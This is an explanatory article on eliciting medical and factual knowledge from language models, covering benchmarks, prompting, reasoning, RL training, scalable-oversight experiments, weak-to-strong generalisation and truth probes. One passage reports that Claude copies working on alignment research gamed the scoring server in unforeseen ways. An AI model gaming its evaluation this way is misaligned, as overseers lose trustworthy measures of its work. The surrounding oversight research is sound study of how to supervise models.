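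The share of cases in which a relevant condition was named fell by about 26 percentage points between the full scenario and the conversation, and by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the participant's final answer, though only some of this decline is a failure of the model.

In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message contained only part of the information needed. In seven of these, the participant mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked, but in the other nine they never did. A doctor reading the same messages would have lacked the same facts.

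A doctor would ask for missing facts. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested how much such questions help. Through the Fitbit app, the study randomly assigned 13,917 people with real symptoms to one of five chatbots, all built on Google's Gemini. One followed the user's lead, while the other four interviewed the user before listing five possible diagnoses. The interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate, judged against diagnoses that participants had received from health professionals.

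Two of the interviewers used the standard questions doctors learn for taking a history, and the other two chose their own. The first pair's accuracy was 77.5% and the second's was 72.1%, which is not a significant difference. The underlying model could therefore work out useful questions without a list, but it used this ability much less when nobody told it to conduct an interview. The habit of answering whatever the user has just said seems to have displaced it. The interviewers also had more detailed instructions in other respects, so the extra information may not account for the whole gain.

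Some errors in Bean and colleagues' trial came more directly from the models. One model focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the case. Another gave a British participant part of an American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation, as if it were continuing advice written for other countries. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

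The largest loss came after the model had named a relevant condition. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were relevant. Of the conditions that participants wrote down at the end, 38.7% were relevant, so participants chose hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Ranking the suggestions well and explaining the ranking might have prevented some of this loss, but the model had already produced the relevant knowledge.

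Missing facts and poor communication fit the evidence better than an inability to recognise diseases described in patients' own words. The models may have had that second problem despite scoring 94.9%, because doctors wrote the scenarios with the relevant details neatly laid out, as in an exam question, and the models may have recognised only the type of question. Newer results make this unlikely to be the main explanation, at least for newer models. When Fraile Navarro and colleagues rewrote cases in patients' language but kept every fact, accuracy with a letter answer rose slightly. In the Fitbit study, clinicians who read the same conversations produced less accurate lists of diagnoses than the chatbots did, so everyday wording did not seem to particularly handicap the model.

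Neither exam scores nor simulated patients predicted how well real people did when using the models. Models sometimes scored above 80% on MedQA questions about the same conditions for which their users scored below 20%. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient, it named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its results for individual scenarios were unrelated to those of the human participants.

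### Where health chatbots stand now

The models in Bean and colleagues' trial are well behind current ones. HealthBench, OpenAI's main test of health conversations, marks a model's replies against criteria written by physicians. In older figures from OpenAI, GPT-4o scored 32.0 on it and 0.0 on its hardest questions. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, scored 56.9 and 34.2. Much of this progress had come by the time of o3, which scored 59.8 and 31.6 in the older figures. OpenAI thinks the main test is now close to the point where differences between top models are mostly noise.

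The company recommends a newer test, HealthBench Professional, which covers the questions clinicians ask. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on it, against 43.7 for physicians. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the rival models Claude Fable 5 at 60.9, Claude Opus 5 at 56.4 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at 52.1.

About a third of the test comes from doctors who were deliberately looking for weaknesses, and OpenAI gave the hardest conversations extra weight, so a score of 64.7 does not mean that a third of the answers were wrong. Long answers also tend to score higher because they have more chances to satisfy a criterion. A model could therefore raise its score by learning to write more, so OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000.

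These tests use prepared conversations, so they can't show whether a patient will mention the right symptom or follow the right suggestion. Models do seem to have got better at asking for the information they need. OpenAI reports that when physicians compared replies to typical health conversations, they found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to ask for missing context than older models or other physicians did. Those other physicians, however, were writing replies rather than talking to a patient in person.

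Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that Google has begun testing a chatbot at a hospital, where it took the medical histories of 98 people while physicians watched every conversation. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for the safety reasons set beforehand, but they made corrections or additions in up to six of them. All the patients used the chatbot, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse without it.

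## Getting at the knowledge from outside: prompts, reasoning and training

People can change how a model uses its knowledge without examining its activations. They can write a better prompt, let the model reason in writing before it answers, or train it further on questions with known answers. This is easiest when somebody can check the model's answers, and much harder in the situation Cotra described, where nobody involved knows enough medicine to check them.

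### Medprompt

Med-PaLM 2, a Google model with extra training on medical questions, held the highest score on MedQA, 86.5%, until November 2023. Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, beat that score with GPT-4, a general model, without changing its parameters. GPT-4 scored 81.4% with five sample questions and answers in the prompt, and 90.2% with a more elaborate prompting method called Medprompt.

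Medprompt needs a bank of practice questions with known answers. GPT-4 first writes out its reasoning for each of these, and the program throws away the ones it gets wrong. Each new question then goes through three steps:

1. The program finds the five practice questions closest in meaning to the new one and puts them in the prompt, along with GPT-4's reasoning.
2. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning for the new question and chooses an option.
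3. The program repeats this until it has five answers, shuffling the options each time, and takes the most frequent one.

The written reasoning added 3.4 percentage points, and the examples and the vote added about 2.2 each, although these gains depend on the order in which the researchers added the parts. GPT-4 also scored higher when the examples used its own explanations (86.9%) than when they used explanations clinicians had written for Med-PaLM 2 (83.8%), with five fixed examples and no vote in both cases.

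Medprompt counts as directing a model because someone can set it up beforehand and use it on questions whose answers they don't know. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each test until they had finished designing the prompt, and GPT-4 did slightly better on that fifth than on the rest. But nothing in the method is specific to medicine. Compared with asking the bare question, it raised GPT-4's scores by an average of 7.1 points on the medical tests and 7.3 points on tests in subjects such as law, accounting and nursing. Some of the gain had little to do with knowledge. For example, GPT-4 tended to choose options in certain positions, and shuffling the options corrected this.

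### Prompting models that already think

A year later, Medprompt was mostly obsolete. In *From Medprompt to o1* (2024), Nori, Usuyama and colleagues tested o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained to think before answering. It scored 96.0% on MedQA with a plain prompt. It also scored 98.2% on questions from a Japanese medical licensing exam held after its training data ended, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

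Adding five examples to the prompt lowered o1-preview's MedQA score. Voting over several runs still helped, but it was expensive. The cheaper GPT-4o, given a few examples, answered all 1,273 MedQA questions with 88% accuracy for about $5. GPT-4o with Medprompt reached 92% for about $50, and five runs of o1-preview reached 96% for about $500.

Telling a model to reason step by step, once standard advice, has also become less dependable. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (2025) tested 95 models on clinical text with and without this instruction. The instruction lowered the scores of 82, though stronger models lost less. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (2026) cites other work in which the benefit shrank in newer models and sometimes reversed.

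Part of the apparent decline may come from how researchers measure the benefit. They usually compare a model's score when it reasons in writing with its score when they ask for a direct answer, but many models reason in writing even then. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (Ariel, Hadad and colleagues, 2026) reports that 29 open models told to show no working still answered at length about a third of the time. Of 20 published comparisons, 16 did nothing to prevent this. The most accurate of the paper's 36 models gained only 2.7 points from reasoning when it was merely asked for direct answers in the comparison, but 16.0 points when it was forced to give them. A small published gain may therefore mean that the model was already reasoning. This is hard to check in the leading models because their makers no longer let users switch reasoning off.

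### Why thinking helps with a single fact

Thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that Calderon and colleagues' models had encoded but could not recall directly. The reason is less obvious than it is for arithmetic, where written working clearly helps, because there is nothing to work out when a model names the disease that causes Koplik spots.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, looked for the reason, using three models that can answer with thinking switched on or off. They asked 2,000 factual questions, about 95% of which needed only one step, and sampled up to 100 answers to each. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If p is the chance that a single answer to a question is right, then

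pass@k = average over all questions of 1 − (1 − p)^k.

A question that the model gets right 1% of the time adds almost nothing to pass@1, but the model has a 63% chance of getting it right at least once in 100 tries. Pass@k at high k therefore shows which answers a model can produce at all.

Thinking raised pass@k for all three models on both sets of questions, and the gain was often larger at high k. In one case it nearly doubled the score. Thinking therefore made likely answers more likely and also let the models reach some answers they would almost never have given without it. Questions that needed several steps did not benefit more than the others, but there were too few of them to be sure.

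Thinking may help because it gives the model more computation. Every extra token allows another pass through the layers, and later positions can draw on the results. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the thinking of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the uninformative sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy on a single answer rose from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, a set of difficult factual questions, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, which uses simple question templates. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so being in thinking mode does not explain the whole gain. Longer filler eventually stopped helping, and on SimpleQA Verified performance declined beyond about 2,000 tokens. No amount of filler fully matched real thinking.

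So the content of the thinking must matter too. It often mentioned facts related to the question but rarely contained a chain of logic. Gekhman and colleagues extracted these facts and removed any that repeated the question or gave away the answer. They then switched thinking off and added the remaining facts to the prompt. Gemini did much better with these facts than with meaningless text of about the same length, and regained most of the benefit of thinking.

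Gemini gave a wrong name for the tenth king of Nepal when thinking was off. With thinking on, it listed the kings in order and got the answer right. It also got the answer right with thinking off when the prompt listed the other kings, but when meaningless text replaced that list, it named the seventh king. This fits the idea that recalling a stored fact depends on cues. The model has probably processed many lists of kings, and a partial list resembles the text in which it learned the missing name. A model asked about Koplik spots might similarly benefit from first writing down what it can recall about childhood rashes.

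The risk is that some of these facts will be false. The researchers had a model with web search check every fact in the thinking. When all the facts were correct, 41.4% of final answers on SimpleQA Verified were right, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. On EntityQuestions the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%.

Much of this difference arises because hard questions lead to both false facts and wrong answers. When Gekhman and colleagues compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but still there. They did not test the effect of inserting false facts, so this does not quite prove that the false facts caused the wrong answers. Using only thinking with no false facts raised expected accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3% on SimpleQA Verified and from 56.9% to 59.8% on EntityQuestions. But a system that can search the web to check its intermediate facts could often look up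 the answer instead.

### Training a model to think for recall

Developers train models to reason mostly by rewarding right answers in mathematics and programming, which may not teach them to use reasoning to recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) found signs of this in four reasoning models. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt improved their factual recall by 0.8 points on average. In mathematics, where they had already been trained to reason, the same addition made three of the four slightly worse. GPT-5.2, the strongest, improved at both recall and mathematics.

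Ma and Hewitt then trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model, on trivia questions using reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model tries a question several times, and a program gives each attempt a reward. Training makes an attempt more likely if its reward was above the average for that question and less likely if it was below. With K attempts and rewards r_1 to r_K, the adjustment for attempt k is proportional to

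A_k = r_k − (r_1 + … + r_K) / K.

Suppose one of eight attempts is right and scores 1, while the others score 0. The average is 0.125, so A_k is +0.875 for the right attempt and −0.125 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every A_k is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

Training on TriviaQA raised the model's accuracy on new TriviaQA questions from 60.1% to 70.0%, and on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, from 30.7% to 34.9%. These scores include any answer that contained the right one. Under exact matching, the TriviaQA score rose much more, from 36.5% to 63.6%, but the reward had favoured exact matches, so part of this gain probably came from the model learning to answer in the expected form.

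The trained model's thinking did not look much better. Its average length grew from 94 to 107 tokens, and when the trained model succeeded where the original had failed, it often stated the right answer sooner. Ma and Hewitt point out that the right thinking for recall is whatever brings up the memory, so people may not be able to follow it.

### Making rare answers come first

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, left thinking out altogether. They told three open models with seven or eight billion parameters to answer factual questions directly and rewarded them only for being right. Before testing, they removed every question about a fact that also appeared in the training questions, so the training could not have taught the models the tested facts. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, in per cent:

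| Training | TriviaQA | Natural Questions | PopQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 63.54 | 30.15 | 23.52 | 5.43 |
| Copying right answers from the dataset | 62.35 | 29.45 | 29.52 | 5.43 |
| Copying its own right answers | 65.21 | 36.70 | 27.75 | 5.52 |
| Reinforcement learning | 69.89 | 46.39 | 31.44 | 4.74 |

The other two models improved by 13 to 14 points on Natural Questions, and a model with 72 billion parameters improved from 34.64% to 49.61%. Some of the improvement may come from learning what kind of answer the dataset requires, but that can't explain all of it, because training on one dataset also helped on others, apart from SimpleQA.

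Training improved the models' recall even of facts they had never practised. To see what had changed, Yang and colleagues took questions that the models had got wrong before training and counted how often the right answer had appeared in 128 random attempts at that stage. If it had appeared 9 to 16 times, the trained models gave it as their first choice in about 52% of cases. If it had appeared at least 65 times, they did so in about 84% of cases. Even if it had never appeared, they did so in 6–13% of cases.

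So the original model could already produce most of the right answers, but was unlikely to do so on any given attempt. On Natural Questions, one or two attempts by a trained model were often as good as 16 or 32 by the original, and with 256 attempts the difference nearly disappeared. Under the pass@k formula, for example, raising the chance of a right answer from 5% to 60% makes a single attempt far more reliable but makes little difference over 256 attempts, which would almost certainly have included the right answer even at 5%.

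Some of those 256 attempts succeed by luck, particularly when a question has few plausible answers, so the original models had not necessarily stored every fact they eventually produced. But luck less easily explains why, after training, the right answer became the first choice for facts absent from the training questions. Most plausibly, the training strengthened some general process of recall, although Yang and colleagues did not look inside the models to identify it.

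The most useful training questions were the ones the models had failed in all 128 attempts. These made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced 83% of the full gain. A set of the same size produced 70% when the models had got its questions right 3 to 64 times, and 31% when they had got them right at least 65 times. A model that fails 128 times may still be able to produce the right answer. If the answer's probability is one in 500, the model has a 77% chance of missing it in 128 attempts, but may well find it over a long training run. The right answer then earns a reward far above the average for its group, so training makes it much more likely. A model learns little from questions it nearly always gets right.

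This training did little on SimpleQA, where the models started at about 4–5% and none improved by as much as a percentage point. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of rewards, since nearly every group of attempts would have been entirely wrong. But models this small may also never have stored most of the facts in SimpleQA. Failed training therefore doesn't show whether a model never learned a fact or learned it but never happened to produce it.

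Rewarding right answers also requires a way to identify them. When Yang and colleagues required exact wording instead of letting a language model judge the meaning, Llama reached only 32.12% on Natural Questions. A medical version would need a grader that accepts "rubeola" for "measles" and, if the answers are longer than a name, can tell good advice from bad.

### Sandwiching: can people who know less get the best answer?

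All these methods use an answer key at some stage. Cotra proposed sandwiching as a way to practise for when there isn't one. Researchers choose a task, such as giving medical advice, on which a model knows more than the participants but less than experts. The participants try to get the model to do the task well, without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts check the result only once the participants are satisfied. The aim is to find a method that people can trust the first time they use it, without an expert check.

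Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, ran a first, simplified version. Participants chatted with an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters while they answered multiple-choice questions. One group got questions from MMLU, many of which need specialist knowledge. The other got questions from QuALITY about a 5,000-word story and had five minutes for each, too little time to read the story. The figures are percentages of right answers:

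| | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| Participants alone | 57.2 | 48.6 |
| Model alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6 | 66.9 |
| Participants with the model | 75.4 | 76.8 |
| Participants with the model, answers pooled | 78.0 | 86.0 |
| Published estimate for experts | 90.0 | 93.5 |

The participants and the model did better together than either did alone. On MMLU, participants found it useful to ask for definitions and individual facts before asking the question itself. Some asked separately whether each option was true, resetting the conversation each time. Participants learned to trust the model's facts more than its long arguments, and noticed that it sometimes agreed with their misunderstandings.

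This result looks much better than that of Bean and colleagues' later trial, in which people with a chatbot were worse at naming a relevant condition than people without one. But Bowman and colleagues' participants had every question in writing, with the right answer among the options, whereas the people in Bean's trial had to decide which symptoms to mention. Bowman's participants were also told the right answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of asking worked. This removes much of the difficulty that sandwiching is meant to study. Bowman and colleagues also left out one of the five people in each group for doing too well without the model.

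More worryingly, the participants were overconfident. When their pooled answer to an MMLU question had the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81% of the time. Sometimes they had believed a false claim because the model made it sound plausible and they didn't know enough to doubt it.

### Weak-to-strong generalisation

The people in a sandwiching experiment are slow and expensive, so Collin Burns and colleagues proposed in 2023 that a weaker model could take their place. In *weak-to-strong generalisation*, the weak model labels a set of examples, with many mistakes, and researchers train a stronger model on those labels. They then measure how much of the stronger model's ability this has brought out:

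performance gap recovered = (student's score − weak teacher's score) / (strong model's best score − weak teacher's score).

The strong model's best score is its accuracy after training on the true labels. Suppose a small model judges medical claims with 60% accuracy, and a large one reaches 90% after training on true labels. If the large model reaches 75% after training on the small model's labels, it has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap. A value of 0 would mean that the large model had only matched the small one's accuracy.

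A large student model can do better than its teacher because it starts with some knowledge of its own. If the student already represents whether a medical claim is correct, that representation may fit the teacher's labels better than any other simple pattern, even though many of the labels are wrong. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies this mathematically in small two-layer networks, assuming that the student already has some knowledge of the task from earlier training. The explanation works best if the teacher's mistakes are scattered. If the teacher always labels claims that antibiotics cure colds as correct, the student may learn that mistake as part of the task.

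*Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students often outperform their teachers but usually perform worse than models trained on true labels. It tries to close this gap by learning which of the teacher's labels to trust. *DC-W2S* (2026) selects the more useful labels for training models on biological reasoning.

In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, two people spent seven days improving existing methods for training a strong model with four billion parameters using a teacher with half a billion, and they recovered 23% of the gap. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for another five days and recovered 97%, at a cost of about $18,000.

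The copies could send their results to a server for scoring. This scoring needs the true labels, which are missing in the situation this research is meant to prepare for. Anthropic's technical account reports that the copies also found ways to game the scoring that the researchers had not foreseen. Anthropic now sees designing good tests as the main bottleneck. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the gains then vanished in production, so the 97% result on one pair of small models is weak evidence about other cases.

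### Training a model on its own labels

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, dispensed with the teacher as well. Their method lets a base model label the examples itself, looking for a set of labels that fit together. For a set D of examples x_i with labels y_i, the score is

U(D) = α · [sum over i of log P(y_i | x_i, all the other labelled examples)] − (number of contradictions).

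The sum is high if the model can predict each label from all the others, and α sets how much this counts. If the examples are claims about diseases and most of the labels are medically correct, the model can pick up that pattern and predict the remaining ones confidently. Mixed-up labels are harder to predict. The labels would also be easy to predict if every claim were labelled "true", so the score subtracts a penalty for contradictions, such as accepting two different answers to the same question. The program starts with a few random labels, usually eight, then adds or changes one at a time, mostly keeping changes that improve the score. Researchers can then train the model on the labels or put them in its prompt as examples.

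A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 90.9% at judging answers to TruthfulQA's questions after training on its own labels, and 92.0% after training on the true ones. This bears on Demski's question of whether a model keeps facts apart from what people say about them. The result suggests that the model does so for well-known myths, and that it can be trained to use the distinction without the true labels. However, TruthfulQA has been public since 2021, and nobody outside Meta can check whether it was in Llama's training data.

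The method also worked on a task that people do poorly. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, the model had to pick the one written by the man. People were right 60% of the time, and the model about 80%, whether it used its own labels or the true ones. Wen and colleagues also used the method to help train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, this assistant matched one trained with human labels, scoring higher on chat and safety and lower on mathematics and programming.

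They also designed a task to make the method fail. The model had to pick the better of two poems, where the "better" one was always the one that mentioned the sun. It did no better than guessing, because its idea of a good poem had nothing to do with the sun. The method can only bring out a distinction that is already prominent in the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reaches the related theoretical conclusion that such methods work when what the model learned in its original training is a good guide to the task.

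A more dangerous failure occurs when something else is more salient than the truth. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether statements about politics were factually correct. Nearly every method produced labels that agreed more with the statements' political leaning than with their accuracy. On mathematics problems, most methods lost more than ten points when the prompt mentioned that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct label, as about mathematics.

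Canavan and colleagues did not test Wen and colleagues' method, but they did test one that needs less computation and produces labels of similar accuracy. They warn that such failures can go unnoticed. A model labelling medical claims might sort them by whether they sound like official health advice. The labels would be consistent with one another and usually right. The errors would fall mainly where the official advice was out of date, which is where someone hoping to learn from the model would most need correct labels, and no answer key would reveal the mistakes.

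### How much remains unused

In early 2023, GPT-4 scored about 81% on MedQA. Medprompt then raised the score by almost nine points without changing the model's parameters, and with 20 examples and 11 votes GPT-4 reached 90.6%. The first score could have been mistaken for a fair measure of GPT-4's medical ability, because nothing in it indicated that a higher one was possible. Even 90.6% isn't necessarily the limit, since the result of any outside method only shows the minimum a model can do. To discover that a model could have done better, people need a better method and a way to recognise better answers.

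Comparing a method with training on true labels does not show whether the method brought out everything the model knows, because training on true labels is also an outside method. Wen and colleagues' model nearly matched the version trained on true labels, but both versions may have left the same knowledge unused.

These methods also don't reveal which stored pattern produced an answer. A model's written thinking need not show this either. Repeating "Let me think." improved Gemini's answers without mentioning a single fact, so whatever the model retrieved did not appear in the text. A more accurate answer is valuable to a patient even if nobody can explain where it came from, but someone supervising a model that knows more than they do has reason to care whether the answer came from medical evidence or from a pattern that usually agrees with it. Bowman and colleagues acknowledged that their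 participants could get only what the model would say when asked directly, and they expected that tools for examining its internals might bring out a good deal more.

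## Reading answers from activations with probes

Probes, small classifiers trained on a model's activations, are the simplest of these tools. If a probe can classify medical claims as true or false, people might be able to catch the model's wrong answers by comparing them with the probe's scores.

### How to build a linear probe

Researchers start with statements they know to be true or false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) collected about 5,900 statements about what drugs treat, such as "Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina", which is false because zolpidem is a sleeping pill. Researchers then run each statement through the model and record h, the residual stream at the last token in one layer. They use the last token because its position can draw on the whole statement.

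A linear probe turns h into a probability:

p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The vector μ is the average of the training vectors, and w holds one weight for each number in h. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) use this formula in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* and call w the *truth direction*. The probability increases as h lies further along w.

The usual way to find w is logistic regression, which minimises

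average over i of log(1 + e^(−y_i w · (h_i − μ))) + a penalty for large weights,

where y_i is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Each term is small if the probe is confidently right and large if it is confidently wrong. A simpler method subtracts the average vector of the false statements from that of the true ones and uses the difference as w. Here is the simpler method with invented activations of only two numbers each:

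| Training statement | True? | Activations h |
|---|---|---|
| Ampicillin is a penicillin | Yes | (4, 1) |
| Measles causes Koplik spots | Yes | (2, 1) |
| Zolpidem is indicated for the treatment of angina | No | (1, 3) |
| Aspirin is a penicillin | No | (1, 1) |

The activations average (3, 1) for the true statements and (1, 2) for the false ones, so w = (2, −1) and μ = (2, 1.5). Suppose the activations for a new statement, "Insulin is indicated for the treatment of diabetes", are (3, 2). Then w · (h − μ) = 2 × 1 − 1 × 0.5 = 1.5, and p(true) = σ(1.5), or about 0.82.

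In Llama 3.1 8B, h has 4,096 numbers, and a probe with that many weights can fit its training statements partly by chance, so researchers test it on other statements. They also have to choose which layer to probe. Ye and colleagues train one probe per layer and keep the one with the highest AUC on a separate set of questions (an AUC of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

### Whether models separate good advice from nonsense

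Demski's doubt about Cotra's proposal also applies to probes. If GPT-3 had stored sound medicine and nonsense together without marking which was which, a probe would have no difference to detect. A probe that succeeds on statements much like its training examples doesn't fully answer this doubt, because the labels may have supplied the distinction. Success on subjects the labels did not cover is more convincing.

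For simple facts, models clearly separate true from false. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 probe by Bürger and colleagues that classified unambiguous statements with 94% accuracy from layer 12 of Llama 3 8B. Medicine is harder. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) paired each of 500 MedQA exam questions with its right answer and one wrong answer. A language model rewrote every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's words, clinical shorthand and internet slang. The researchers then asked four open models with two to eight billion parameters whether each answer was medically correct, and trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions.

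On the other 100 questions in textbook style, the probes' average AUC was 0.775, and they classified about 70% of answers correctly. The researchers then changed one thing at a time:

| What differed from the training questions | Average change in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialty | −0.03 |
| Writing style | −0.10 |
| Source: medical questions from MMLU | −0.12 |
| Source: MedMCQA, from Indian entrance exams | −0.21 |

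A probe trained on some specialties worked almost as well on others, which suggests that the models have a general way of separating right medical answers from wrong ones. The probes also did at least as well on rare diseases as on common ones. But on MedMCQA their AUC was only 0.52 to 0.60. Rewriting those questions in MedQA's style did not help, so Mishra and colleagues suspect that MedMCQA's wrong options are of a different kind from MedQA's, though they reached this explanation by ruling out others. These results fit Demski's earlier guess that the truth lay somewhere between his two pictures.

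Some of the failures may be due to missing knowledge. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad point out that the labels reflect what people know, and that a small model may never have learned the answer. They also tested statements about invented drugs and diseases, such as "Alostat is indicated for the treatment of candigemia". An ordinary probe has only two classes, so it can only place these statements somewhere between true and false, often with confidence. In the 16 open models they studied, such statements had their own signal, distinct from those for true and false. An ordinary probe would miss this signal, and could give a patient a confident verdict on something the model never learned.

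### One truth direction or several

Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama 3.1 8B, it was nearly perfect on these from layer 4 onwards, but in layers 4 to 10 it got negated sentences almost exactly backwards. For example, it rated "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false, apparently because it had learned to detect whether the city and the country belong together. This problem was gone by the middle layers, but Mishra and colleagues found that their medical probes still tended to reject correct sentences containing a negation. Medicine has many such sentences, including warnings that a drug is not safe in pregnancy.

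The truth direction also depends on the task. A probe trained on statements about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities. A probe trained on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the activations did contain the information, but along a different direction. Even putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact changed the truth direction almost completely.

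In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) used seven sets of questions to train probes to predict whether a model's answers were right. Probes trained on one general trivia set worked on the others, but not on the biomedical or mathematics sets. Training on six sets together did not produce a good probe for the seventh. A probe for medical answers would therefore need to be trained on medical answers labelled right or wrong.

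A broader study, *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026), suggests that general and specialised truth directions coexist. Its main model, Llama 3.3 70B, is much larger than those in most probe studies. Probes trained on one of five kinds of statement (definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics) worked well on the other four. They failed on some kinds of lying, but a probe trained on all the kinds of data worked on all of them. So when a probe fails to transfer, a general direction may still exist that training on a single subject did not find.

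One of the failures is important for medical advice. Ying and colleagues asked the model a question, then repeated it with a note from a self-described expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted this as a lie. Probes trained on the five kinds of statement detected such lies with an AUC of about 0.55. Some switches may have been honest, since a doctorate is a reason to take someone's opinion seriously. But the switching resembles the deference that led GPT-4o to explain why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, and a general truth probe might not flag it. Post-training seems to make detection harder. A probe trained on four of the five kinds of statement had an AUC of 0.74 on these cases in the base model and 0.62 in the post-trained one.

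Probes may work better on larger models. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), which tested models of up to 70 billion parameters, found consistent truth directions only in the more capable ones. This evidence does not cover the leading commercial models, because outsiders cannot examine their activations.

### What a probe adds to the model's own judgement

A probe is worth using only if it catches errors that people could not catch by asking the model. On the two larger models in Mishra and colleagues' study, P(True), the model's own rating of a proposed answer, worked about as well as the probe. A doctor also could not treat the probe's score as a probability, because it was off by about 34 percentage points on average.

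In *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) answer the title question with "mostly not". They used 50 labelled questions to compute a truth direction in the activations of each of 12 models with up to 14.8 billion parameters. On three tests of knowledge, this direction was less accurate than the model's own choice among lettered options in all 36 comparisons, by 3.4 to 26 points. But it was usually more accurate than scoring each answer by how likely the model was to write it out. This helps explain why Gekhman and colleagues, whose models were never given a list of options, found that a probe ranked answers 40% better than any output score. Some of the knowledge that seems hidden in that setting shows up in the model's answers once the options are in the prompt.

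TruthfulQA, the test of common myths, was an exception, where the direction outperformed the output in 11 of the 12 models, by up to 41.3 points. Probes may therefore be most useful where a model has learned both a fact and a popular falsehood. But the advantage disappeared in Qwen2.5-14B, and Armstrong and colleagues think the outputs of larger models catch up with the internal signal.

Other studies disagree about how much activations add. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026), adding activations to everything available from the output raised AUC by 0.03 to 0.06 on multiple-choice questions, but by at most 0.004 on a task where the output alone already did very well. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), activations predicted correctness better than features of the prompt by at most about three percentage points, which was within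 the noise. The paper notes that correctness is "a relation between output and world that the model need not represent".

*Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports results more favourable to probes. A linear model trained on the activations with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated economic statistics more accurately than the language model's written answers did, especially for uncommon statistics. This held for language models with one to 70 billion parameters, including one that reasons before answering. Numbers may be a special case, since a model can represent a rough magnitude without being able to produce the right digits.

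### Searching for the truth without labels

All these probes need someone to label which statements are true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which tries to do without labels by using the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

It turns each question into two texts. For "Is it safe to smoke during pregnancy?", x⁺ is the question followed by "Yes" and x⁻ is the question followed by "No". The researchers record the activations for both. From each "Yes" vector they subtract the average of all the "Yes" vectors, and they do the same for "No", so that the probe can't simply detect which word comes last. They then look for a linear probe p that minimises the average of

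[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The first term is small if the two probabilities add up to one. Without the second term, a probe could score perfectly by always giving 0.5. If p is 0.1 for "Yes" and 0.9 for "No", the loss is 0 + 0.01 = 0.01. If p is 0.5 for both, the loss is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25. If p is 0.9 for both, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45.

Across ten sets of questions and five models, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The CCS loss is the same if every answer is reversed, so the researchers used whichever version scored better on the test. CCS also seemed to resist misleading prompts. When a prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 82%. Correctly answered questions at the start had a similar effect,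 so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop, which weakens the evidence that the model "knew better".

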